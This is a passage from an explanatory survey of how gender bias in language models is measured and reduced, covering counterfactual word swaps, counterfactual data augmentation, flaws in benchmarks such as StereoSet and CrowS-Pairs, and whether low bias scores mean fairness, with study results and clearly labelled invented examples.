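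Using the same random seed is enough if the program begins drawing numbers at the first new token after each prompt. But if the researcher changes a word in the middle of a generated text and continues from there, reusing the seed would start the draws at the wrong position. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the state of the random number generator at every token.

Sharing random draws between two texts helps less as the texts get longer. Changing a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve at first left the story the same word for word, but then it took a different course. Once the stories diverge, the shared draws apply to different sentences and no longer keep the texts similar. Removing the word "trusty" from the description of the captain's ship also changed the story. Shared draws remove much of the sampling noise but not the model's sensitivity to wording, so researchers still need a paraphrase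 baseline. Shared draws are unnecessary when researchers can read the relevant probability directly.

Chatzi and colleagues used shared draws to study the effect of sex on income in 114 invented census records written by Llama 3 8B-Instruct. Each record listed age and sex, then details such as marital status and occupation, then income. They changed the sex and had the model rewrite either the income alone or everything after the sex. Rewriting everything is closer to counterfactual fairness because the person's occupation can also change. With both methods, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to male. This pattern was not visible in the original records, where men and women had the same median income.

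### Consistent direction across wordings

Defenders of word swaps can argue that many edits together provide good evidence even if each one is ambiguous. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a similar argument about weight loss. Researchers can't assign people to lose weight, only to diets or exercise programmes that also affect health in other ways. But if several programmes cause weight loss by different mechanisms and improve health by similar amounts, the weight loss itself is probably responsible.

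For gender, the equivalent is to repeat the swap in many wordings and see whether the outcome keeps shifting in the same direction. Here are invented log-probabilities of "nurse":

| Wording | Man | Woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The … worked as a | −7.0 | −6.5 | 0.5 |
| The … works as a | −6.2 | −5.8 | 0.4 |
| The … had a job as a | −5.5 | −4.9 | 0.6 |
| The … was employed as a | −7.6 | −7.1 | 0.5 |

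Rewording the man's prompt changes the log-probability by up to 2.1, much more than the gender swap does, so the gender swap would not stand out in a test that compared only the size of the changes. But "nurse" is about 1.5 to 1.8 times as likely for the woman in every row, which would be hard to explain as a general sensitivity to wording.

Chen and colleagues follow a similar logic in OccuGender, changing the job and averaging the predicted gender over 50 templates. An average can hide disagreement between templates, so it helps to report how many templates yield the same predicted gender.

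Consistent results don't rule out a cause that all the versions share. If every male name in a test is one token and every female name is two, the results could agree across 50 templates and still reflect tokenisation rather than gender. Researchers can check this by varying how they indicate gender, with pronouns, nouns and names, and by matching the names for frequency and token count.

They can also compare occupations. If changing "he" to "she" makes every job title less likely, the cause may be some general property of the word "she". But such a property would probably shift "nurse" and "engineer" in the same direction, so it is a poor explanation if "nurse" becomes more likely and "engineer" less likely. The biography test measures "professor" relative to "nurse" and swaps gender both ways, so it is much better evidence of a gendered association than a count of changed answers.

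## What does counterfactual training show when its test uses the same swaps?

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds swapped copies of texts to a model's training data, and many bias tests compare a model's output on a text and its swapped version. If both use the same swaps, the training teaches the model to pass the test. Take an invented set of 60 sentences:

| Sentence | Original count | Count after CDA |
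|---|---|---|
| He is a doctor | 30 | 35 |
| He is a nurse | 10 | 25 |
| She is a doctor | 5 | 35 |
| She is a nurse | 15 | 25 |

A model that reproduces the original frequencies gives "doctor" a probability of 75% after "He is a" and 25% after "She is a", a log-probability gap of 1.10. After CDA, both probabilities are 58% and the gap is zero.

The improvement is real, because the model treats "he" and "she" alike in these sentences. But the zero result follows from how CDA builds the training data, and it doesn't show what the model would write after "Mary is a" or in a bedtime story.

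### The same swap in training and testing

Lu and colleagues expected this effect. They used the naive dictionary swap to define their bias test, and wrote that training on naive swaps should therefore remove the measured bias completely. They trained a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, on Wikipedia text and measured its average absolute log-probability gap across occupations. They also measured its perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well:

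| Training | Bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.054 | 83.39 |
| Original text and grammatical swaps | 0.029 | 84.03 |
| Original text and naive swaps | 0.008 | 83.63 |
| Original text, with gender removed from the word embeddings afterwards | 0.015 | 1128.15 |

The typical probability gap fell from 5.5% to 0.8% with naive swaps, but only to 2.9% with grammatical ones. The grammatical swap produces better sentences but scored worse, probably because it leaves pronouns unchanged when they refer to named people. Such pronouns are common in Wikipedia articles, so many of the added copies repeat the original association. The test prompts, such as "He is a", contain no names and match the naive swap exactly. The naive swap's lower score is therefore poor evidence that it produces a less biased model.

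The last row of the table shows another way to get a low bias score. Removing gender from the trained model's embeddings cut the measured bias by 72%, but the model could then hardly predict text.

### GPT-2 and the equitability ratio

The test that Gupta and colleagues used for GPT-2 has less in common with the training, because its prompts about professions name no gender. For each of 18 groups of professions, they calculated an equitability ratio, for which 1 means parity, from the numbers of continuations with male (m) and female (f) gender polarity:

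Equitability ratio = min(m / f, f / m)

For the GPT-2 texts that Dhamala and colleagues collected for BOLD, the ratio of the smaller gender count to the larger is 0.63 in healthcare (43 male and 68 female texts) and 0.13 in science and technology (146 male and 19 female). The ratio doesn't show which gender is more common, and it ignores neutral texts.

Gupta and colleagues added swapped texts to the training data and altered the probabilities that the model learns from in knowledge distillation. In this method, a "student" model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a "teacher" model as well as to predict the actual text. If the teacher gives "nurse" a probability of 0.004 after "He works as a" and 0.02 after "She works as a", their "max" rule sets the student's target to 0.02 in both cases, before rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

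They applied this to the smallest GPT-2, using the same model as teacher and student, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, which has no teacher:

| Training of GPT-2 small | Average ratio | Lowest ratio of any group | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.561 | 0.311 | 25.17 |
| Altered probabilities only | 0.489 | 0.268 | 26.97 |
| Swapped texts only | 0.821 | 0.598 | 26.60 |
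| Swapped texts and altered probabilities | 0.884 | 0.687 | 27.61 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on original and swapped texts | 0.899 | 0.673 | 28.56 |

Most of the improvement came from the swapped texts. Changing the probabilities alone made the ratio worse, perhaps because the model was still learning to predict the original texts, which kept their gendered associations.

Altered probabilities did help a distilled GPT-2 with six layers instead of 12. Its ratio was 0.492 after ordinary distillation, 0.565 with altered probabilities, 0.748 with swapped texts and 0.901 with both. Using both raised perplexity only from 40.88 to 41.73.

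For GPT-2 small, ordinary fine-tuning raised perplexity by 13%. The swaps may not have caused all of this increase, since perplexity also rose in the model trained without swapped texts. A model fine-tuned on the original texts alone would have separated the effect of the swaps from that of fine-tuning itself, but Gupta and colleagues report such a model only for the distilled version. Human readers rated the original model's texts slightly higher, at 3.01 out of 6 on average, compared with 2.71 for a less biased version.

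The test isn't independent of the training, even though its prompts name no gender, because the ratio is based on much the same words that the swaps balance. CDA gives every text containing "she" a copy containing "he", so male and female words become equally common after any neutral opening, which pushes the ratio towards 1 for every profession. The results do show that this balance carries over to new prompts.

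### Embeddings and biographies

Gupta and colleagues also ran two tests that are less closely related to the swaps. The first measures whether male and female words lie closer to different topics in the model's embeddings, where an effect size of 0 means no difference. For the second, they trained a classifier to identify a person's profession from GPT-2's internal representations of a biography, and calculated the average difference between men and women in the share of correct answers.

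| Test of GPT-2 small | Original | Swapped texts | Swapped texts and altered probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings: names, career or family | 0.326 | 0.218 | 0.293 |
| Embeddings: gendered words, maths or arts | −0.139 | 0.162 | 0.325 |
| Embeddings: gendered words, science or arts | −0.040 | 0.752 | 0.268 |
| Biographies: gap between men and women | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.107 |

The average size of the embedding effects rose from 0.17 to 0.38 with swapped texts and to 0.30 with both changes. The biography gap stayed at about 10 percentage points, although deleting words such as "he" and "she" from the biographies reduced it to 6.6 points for a distilled GPT-2, with almost no loss of accuracy.

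One reason for the lack of improvement may be that the classifier learned from biographies with their own gender patterns, which CDA hadn't changed. The result therefore doesn't rule out a real change in the text GPT-2 writes. But a developer who used the retrained model to sort job applicants would have no reason to expect a smaller gap.

### Conflicting results on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, tested CDA on the smallest GPT-2 with existing bias benchmarks. They trained the model further on original and swapped sentences from Wikipedia. They also trained a version on Wikipedia without swaps, using more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training:

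| | Original GPT-2 | CDA | Dropout, no swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender (ideal: 50) | 62.65 | 64.02 | 63.06 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (ideal: 50) | 56.87 | 56.87 | 57.63 |
| Embedding test (ideal: 0) | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| Perplexity | 30.16 | 35.34 | 37.37 |

CDA made the StereoSet score slightly worse, raising it to 64.02, and left the CrowS-Pairs score unchanged. The increase is probably not due to one unlucky training run, because 64.02 is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of only 0.26.

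The dropout model's embedding score rose almost as much as the CDA model's, so the extra training on Wikipedia is a more likely cause than the swaps. That training may also explain much of the increase in perplexity. Meade and colleagues also doubt the embedding test because it showed no statistically significant bias in the original GPT-2.

StereoSet doesn't swap the gendered word, so CDA doesn't directly train a model for that test. CrowS-Pairs does swap the group, but some of its pairs use names, as in "John was bad at saving money". The swap list Meade and colleagues used has no names, which may partly explain why the CrowS-Pairs score didn't move.

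*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* reports the opposite result for ordinary CDA. GPT-2's StereoSet score fell from 63.17 to 57.34, and its CrowS-Pairs score from 51.52 to 50.01. The model was trained on news commentary for dozens of passes through the data. The scoring probably differed too, because the original GPT-2 had a language modelling score of 77.46 in this paper, compared with 91.01 in the study by Meade and colleagues.

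Part of the StereoSet improvement may come from damage to the model. The model's language modelling score fell to 69.61, where chance is 50, so it lost 29% of its lead over chance. If it had started answering 29% of the items at random and kept the same associations on the rest, its stereotype score would have fallen to about 59.4, which would explain about two-thirds of the improvement. The context-aware version of CDA reached a stereotype score of 56.13 with a language modelling score of 75.25. By the same calculation, damage would explain only about 1 point of its 7-point improvement, so its result is much better evidence that the associations changed.

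### Training for counterfactual invariance

Developers now train chat models partly by reinforcement learning. A program samples several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how this training affects differences between demographic groups. Counterfactual invariance means that an answer keeps the same substance and tone when an irrelevant attribute in the prompt changes.

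Researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in gender or race, and labelled each pair according to whether the attribute should affect the answer. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, fine-tuned on conversations that mention no people. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone then increased counterfactual bias. The model's yes-or-no decisions about people differed more between groups, and its open-ended answers were rated lower for consistent advice, assumed ability, tone and avoiding needless remarks about demographics.

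The reward model was partly responsible. Demir and colleagues had it score identical answers under male and female versions of a prompt, and the score was higher under the male version in 74% of comparisons. The male version's advantage was 0.379 for answers the language model had written for male prompts, but only 0.088 for those it had written for female prompts. A uniform advantage would have no effect, because the training compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. The difference means that the reward model favoured answers tailored to the gender in the prompt, so the training reinforced the tailoring.

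Response Matching, one of the remedies tested, has the same circularity as CDA. It penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities after the two prompts, which is very close to training on a probability comparison. The resulting model did well on tests with a fixed set of answers but much less well in open-ended writing. Asked about the role of a "male change management executive", it gave a fairly general job description, but for a "female" one it made gender inclusion central to the job. The average difference in next-token probabilities was tiny (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.007), but small differences add up over a long answer. If gender changed one token in 100 at random, 95% of 300-token answers would contain at least one change, and each change can alter the text that follows.

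The most successful method tested compares whole answers. It swaps the gendered words in the answers to one prompt, scores them alongside the answers to the other prompt, and pushes the two average scores closer together. This allows harmless differences in wording. The method got the highest ratings for open-ended answers, but no method kept bias as low as in the starting model. The ratings came from three language models that agreed only modestly, so average ratings are more reliable than ratings of single answers.

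The conclusion depends on which test is used. On BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark about ambiguous situations, the model trained only for helpfulness looked less biased than the starting model, even though its open-ended answers were worse on all four criteria.

### Held-out tests

A held-out test has to differ from the training in a way that would expose a model that has learned only the swaps. The easiest thing to change is the gender cue. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, did this with a large version of BERT. They had the model fill the blank in sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college", and counted how many of its favourite words depended significantly on the person's gender:

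| Gender cue | Original BERT | CDA | More dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns from the list used for the swaps | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| First names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |

CDA removed nearly all of the associations with the listed nouns but hardly any of those with names. Dropout did reduce the associations with names, although that model was less accurate at coreference resolution (88% against 93%). CDA had some effect beyond the word list. In a coreference test, the correlation between the model's choice of "she" and the share of women in an occupation fell from 0.37 to 0.25. A measure of gender gaps in biography classification did not improve (0.29 before CDA and 0.32 after).

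Another option is to retrain part of the model and see whether the bias returns. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) did this in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained coreference systems based on RoBERTa and measured how much better the systems did on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. CDA reduced this gap from 6.63 to 2.30 points. Retraining only the final classification layer then produced a gap of 3.67 points with CDA and 6.07 without it. A little over half of the improvement remained, so CDA had changed more than the last layer.

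The same check revealed a much more superficial change in a biography classifier. Orgad and colleagues balanced its training data by discarding examples until each profession had equal numbers of men and women. The correlation between the classifier's gender gaps and the share of women in each profession fell from 0.76 to 0.32, but rose to 0.70 after they retrained the final layer. This check is particularly relevant for a model that other developers will adapt.

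To test CDA convincingly on GPT-2, researchers could train the model on text with swapped pronouns and nouns, then measure its associations with first names that were not swapped. They would score longer texts as well as next-token probabilities, and use professions and sentence types that are rare in the training data. They would also include a control model given the same amount of extra training on unswapped text. Without this control, they can't separate the effect of the swaps from the effect of the new data, as the embedding scores of Meade and colleagues illustrate.

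Researchers also need to test cases where gender should matter, because a model that ignored gender completely would pass every swap test. Demir and colleagues include such cases, for example a request for notable female film-makers. When they trained on a mixture of prompts, their most successful method preserved the quality of these answers, but the trained model got fewer multiple-choice questions right when the correct answer depended on group differences. A simple test of this kind for GPT-2 is to check that it still uses "she" in a story about somebody's sister.

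## Does a low bias score mean that a model is fair?

A bias score measures how far a model is from some target, so a low score suggests fairness only if the target is right. Most tests of GPT-2 use equality as the target, such as equal probabilities for "he" and "she" or the same output after gendered words are swapped. Other targets are defensible, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

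### Parity, the workforce or public perception

Here are the shares of women that three invented models give for three jobs, next to the shares in an invented workforce:

| | Workforce | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 5% | 50% | 5% | 30% |
| Lawyer | 40% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Nurse | 90% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Average distance from parity (points) | 31.7 | 0 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
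| Average distance from the workforce (points) | 0 | 31.7 | 0 | 23.3 |

Model A is ideal if the goal is parity but the worst of the three if the goal is to match the workforce. Models B and C are equally far from parity, although B matches the workforce and C makes most lawyers women.

Kirk and colleagues matched 44 of the 50 most frequent job titles in 396,000 completions to US employment figures and found that GPT-2 mostly copies or reduces the real imbalance between men and women. GPT-2's share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points above the real share in jobs where women hold less than 25% of positions, and 6.5 points below it in jobs where they hold more than 75%. Exceptions included bus drivers, where GPT-2 produced too few women, and social workers, where it produced too many.

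Kirk and colleagues suggest that people write more about exceptional cases, such as male nurses, which would pull the model towards parity. Random errors could have the same effect, because if only 3% of the workers in a job are women, the model's figure for women can be far too high but not far too low.

In the same data, however, GPT-2 concentrated people, especially women, in fewer jobs than the real workforce does. The five jobs it gave women most often made up 41% of all the jobs it gave them, compared with 17% for the top five in the real workforce. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%. GPT-2 described 11% of women as nurses, while the true share is about 4%.

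These results can both be true. Suppose that 4% of women and 0.5% of men in a workforce of equal numbers are nurses, and that a model generates text in which 12% of women and 1.5% of men are. Women are 89% of nurses in both cases, but the model produces three times as many nurses as there should be. GPT-2 can therefore be fairly accurate about a job's gender split and still exaggerate how many women do it.

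Newer models tend to write about women more often than about men. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to begin a story about a character with a given job. They collected 75 stories for each of 106 jobs and inferred the character's gender from the first name. Depending on the model, women were the main characters in roughly 65% to more than 80% of the stories. In 35 jobs, at least 80% of the characters were women, while only 5 jobs had a similar majority of men. By contrast, men were the main characters in 82% of the largest GPT-2's stories.

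Chen and colleagues also ranked the jobs from most male to most female in each model's output, then compared that order with the workforce and with a 2003 survey of how male or female people consider each job. All ten models were closer to the survey, but often only slightly. GPT-4o, for example, had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the survey and 0.54 with the workforce. The models clearly kept the usual order of jobs while raising the share of women in nearly all of them. Whether they follow stereotypes more than reality is less certain.

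Chen and colleagues suspect that the shift towards women comes from the training that makes models helpful and harmless. Their comparison with GPT-2 is weak evidence for this, because GPT-2 also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) has better evidence from OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published a version after each stage of training. The model wrote stories about people in 15 jobs without being told their gender.

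Compared with the base model, the odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model wrote about women half the time, odds 3.14 times as high would mean writing about them 76% of the time. The base model needed a different prompt, which may explain part of the first increase, but the later versions all had the same prompt. Later training can't fully explain the high share of women, because in a preliminary check the base model's share was already above the workforce data for nearly all of the 84 jobs. The example answers contained only 7.7% more female than male words, a difference Gadhia and colleagues consider too small to explain the shift.

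They also found that when the prompt stated the person's gender, later training made stories about men much more varied in content (by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations). For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after the first stage and not statistically significant after the other two. Counting how often men and women appear would not reveal this difference.

The right target depends on what the model is for. Someone who asks what share of US plumbers are women wants the workforce figure. A publisher of children's books may prefer equal numbers of male and female plumbers, or at least a higher share of women than in the real workforce. Using a workforce figure also means choosing a country and a year, because the share of women in a job differs between countries and changes over time.

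### When men and women should get different answers

Equal treatment is sometimes wrong. The US military draft applies to men but not to women, so a model that gives a man and a woman the same answer about whether they can be drafted misinforms one of them. A doctor would ask a young woman with abdominal pain whether she might be pregnant, and a medical chatbot should do the same. A swap test that counts any difference between answers as bias would penalize a model for responding correctly in both cases.

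Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating all groups alike. In 19 of those, including benchmarks with prompts such as "The woman worked as", it is unclear whether the output should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. Wang and colleagues think such tests are useful for finding things to investigate, but too vague to show whether a model is right to treat two groups differently.

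They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions of their own, on eight topics. In half of the questions, the correct answer picks out one of two groups. In the other half, the correct answer is that the groups don't differ. The benchmark has two scores:

DiffAware = A / N

CtxtAware = A / (A + F)

N is the number of questions where the groups differ, and A is how many of those the model gets right. F is the number of questions where the groups don't differ but the model picks one group anyway.

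A good model needs high scores on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. With 1,000 questions of each kind, a model that always treats groups alike has a DiffAware score of 0. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one when there is one, has a DiffAware score of 1 but a CtxtAware score of 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5.

Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular fairness benchmarks, but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better CtxtAware scores but not better DiffAware scores. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their DiffAware scores in almost every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then denied it.

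This is good evidence that equal treatment and accuracy can conflict, but it doesn't show how often they conflict for gender. Wang and colleagues combined gender with race, religion and other attributes in their scores, and they left out medical questions. Four of the eight topics also depend on values. For example, people disagree about whether there should be a greater effort to increase a group's representation in a job.

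Anyone who writes such a test has to decide where gender should matter. Demir and colleagues added a third label to their prompt pairs, "agnostic", for cases where either the same answer or different answers would be acceptable. They acknowledge that all their labels involve contestable value judgements.

### Faulty items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

A good target doesn't help if the test items are bad. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, read random samples of 100 items from each part of StereoSet and from CrowS-Pairs, looking for faults such as typing errors, unclear stereotypes and comparisons that made no sense:

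| | Items without faults | Items with no faults, or only basic ones such as typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, two sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |

These percentages are approximate because they come from samples of 100, and other readers might be more lenient. But the last column shows that the problem is much broader than spelling.

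One StereoSet item about race starts with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon, then offers two sentences about an exchange student, one calling the student a star of the art shows and the other a star of the football team. A preference for either sentence seems to reveal little about racial stereotypes. A CrowS-Pairs item compares a sentence saying that "house burglars" have probably killed people with their bare hands with one saying the same of "women". A model that gives the burglar sentence a higher probability has learned a reasonable association between burglars and violence, so the comparison is useless for measuring gender bias.

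Blodgett and colleagues also question the ideal score of 50% on both datasets. That target implies that a model should prefer stereotypes as often as their opposites, even if some of the opposites are just as offensive. Some stereotypes are so demeaning that a model should give them a low probability for any group, but the score only measures how often the model prefers stereotypes, not how much probability it gives them.

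### Control groups

StereoSet never swaps the gendered word, and better items wouldn't solve that problem. For *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023) swapped the gender in 250 StereoSet items and scored both versions with RoBERTa, a masked model.

RoBERTa preferred the stereotypical word in 71% of the original items and in 64% of the swapped ones, where the stereotype shouldn't apply. Scores for the two versions correlated at 0.95. Of the items that counted as evidence of a stereotype, 39% showed an even stronger preference after the swap. Word frequency explains part of this, since the model tended to prefer whichever word is more common in books (a correlation of 0.41).

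Pikuliak and colleagues propose subtracting one preference from the other:

f = [ ln p(stereotypical word) − ln p(opposite word) ] for the original group − the same difference for the swapped group

Suppose a model scores "lazy" 0.9 higher than "diligent" in a sentence about women and 0.7 higher in the same sentence about men. StereoSet would count the first result as a stereotype, although most of the preference has nothing to do with women. Subtracting the preference in the sentence about men gives a corrected score of 0.2.

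For the gender items, f averaged 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.25. RoBERTa therefore had gendered associations, but the original score often found them in the wrong items. The two scores agreed on the direction of the bias in only 56% of cases, little more than the 50% expected by chance.

CrowS-Pairs already swaps the group, so it needs a different control. Pikuliak and colleagues changed the stereotype instead, for instance by replacing "weak" with "strong" in a sentence about women and its counterpart about men. If the score reflected the stereotype, the model's preference should have disappeared or reversed. But the scores of the original and altered items correlated at 0.76, and at 0.87 when the change was a negation such as "aren't". Models of this size often handle negation badly, which partly explains the negation result.

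These results are for masked models, so the exact numbers don't carry over to GPT-2. The correction itself would work with GPT-2's log-probabilities.

Even with a perfect control group, a bias score measures only whether a model treats two groups equally. Pikuliak and colleagues point out that a model could direct half its hate speech at men and half at women, and they conclude that equal treatment is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. The draft example suggests that equal treatment isn't always necessary.

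### Pronouns other than "he" and "she"

A model can treat "he" and "she" identically and still handle other pronouns badly. It might never use "they" for one person, or it might ignore a neopronoun such as "xe", which some people use instead of "he", "she" or "they". Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, tested 22 models, including GPT-2, with "he", "she", "they" and eight sets of neopronouns. Their index is the average of seven scores:

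| Scores | Test |
|---|---|
| Pronoun recognition | Does the model continue a text with the pronouns it started with? |
| Sentiment, toxicity and similarity of meaning | How much does the output change when the pronoun in a prompt changes? |
| Stereotypes and occupations | Which pronouns follow prompts such as "My friend is a doctor"? |
| Performance | Does accuracy on maths problems depend on the pronouns in them? |

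This evaluation covers much more than a swap between "he" and "she", and it shows large differences between models. GPT-2 used the right pronouns only 22% of the time on average, compared with 75% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When the prompt didn't specify a gender, none of the models produced neopronouns.

The index still makes some doubtful assumptions. For stereotypes and occupations, the ideal is an equal share for every set of pronouns:

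Score = 1 − average over prompts of Σ (share of each set − 1/G)²

G, the number of pronoun sets, is 10 because Shan and colleagues left out "they", which models use so often that it would dominate the results. A model that uses "he" half the time and "she" the other half scores 0.6. To score 1, it would have to use "thon", a rare neopronoun, as often as "she". Few people would want that from a story generator, and it wouldn't match any real population. Using "they", the most common way to avoid specifying a gender, also can't improve a model's score.

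The formula also doesn't distinguish stereotypes from a general tendency to use one pronoun. A model that uses "she" for every job scores 0.1, and so does one that uses "she" for every nurse and "he" for every engineer.

Pronoun recognition and maths performance have a different formula, in which σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across pronouns and μ is the average:

Score = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

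This score rewards consistency, even when the model is consistently inaccurate. A model that gets each pronoun right 20% of the time scores 1. A model that is right 90% of the time for "he", "she" and "they" and 60% of the time for neopronouns scores 0.84, even though it is more accurate for every pronoun.

The single index can hide these problems. Claude 4 did very well on sentiment and pronoun recognition but poorly on stereotypes, and in an average the strong results offset the weak ones. Wang and colleagues advise against averaging their own eight benchmarks because each involves a different context and different values. That advice seems right here too, and the seven separate scores are more informative than the index.

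### Gender combined with race or class

A low gender score can also hide opposite gaps in different groups. If a model describes White women more favourably than White men and Black women less favourably than Black men by the same amount, the average gender gap is zero.

Kirk and colleagues looked for such combinations by prompting GPT-2 with phrases such as "The Black woman works as a". They then fitted a statistical model for each job:

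log-odds of the job = β₀ + β₁ × woman + γ × group + δ × (woman × group)

The last term, the interaction, measures any effect of being, for example, a Black woman beyond the separate effects of "Black" and "woman". Gender had a significant effect in 71% of the 55 jobs. The interaction was significant in 38% of jobs for Hispanic women and 36% for Black women, but only 16% for White women. Interactions added much less explanatory power than gender did, so gender alone explains most of the pattern.

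A test that swaps "man" for "woman" without mentioning ethnicity would miss important differences between ethnic groups. "Maid" made up 11% of the jobs GPT-2 gave Asian women, compared with 6% for women of unstated ethnicity. "Prostitute" was among the five most common jobs only for Black women, at 5%.

Some of the effect of stating a person's ethnicity may come from the wording, since writers who mention ethnicity often have a reason to. First names from different continents, which don't state an ethnicity, had less effect on the jobs. Kirk and colleagues also tested religion, sexuality and political affiliation, but not class. Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames covered class but not gender, so neither study can show whether a model treats working-class women differently from working-class men.

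### From an association to a harm

Despite these faults, bias scores are useful as diagnostic tests. A developer can run them after every change to a model and look into any sudden shift. Gadhia and colleagues used scores to find out at which stages of training OLMo 3 began to write about more women. Such comparisons need a consistent test with suitable controls, but they don't require agreement on the ideal share of women.

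A claim that a model harms people needs more evidence than a bias score. It has to specify how the model is used, who is affected and what happens to them. Suppose GPT-2 gives "engineer" a lower probability after "She works as an" than after "He works as an". To show that this harms female engineers, a researcher would need to find a hiring tool built on the model, submit applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, and check whether women got fewer interviews because of the tool. A small gap between the tool's ratings of men and women could matter if the tool rejects applicants automatically, while a larger gap might have no effect if a recruiter interviews everyone.

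Kirk and colleagues found that names influenced GPT-2's job predictions less than explicit labels did, which they considered reassuring for CV screening. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they didn't test any screening. Association scores were poor predictors of decisions in the surname study and of bias in longer texts in the study by Lum and colleagues, so a low score is weak evidence that a hiring tool is safe. Pikuliak and colleagues recommend testing the application itself wherever possible.

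Representational harm requires different evidence. Demeaning text has to be read to cause it, so it matters what people ask a model to write and how often the output is demeaning. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) comes closer to this than most template tests, because the use is realistic and the affected people are easy to identify. It compares 67,200 children's stories from 16 models, half of them for a daughter and half for a son, with 12 kinds of narrator and 35 countries. Finding out whether such stories change what girls and boys expect of themselves would require a study of the children who hear them.
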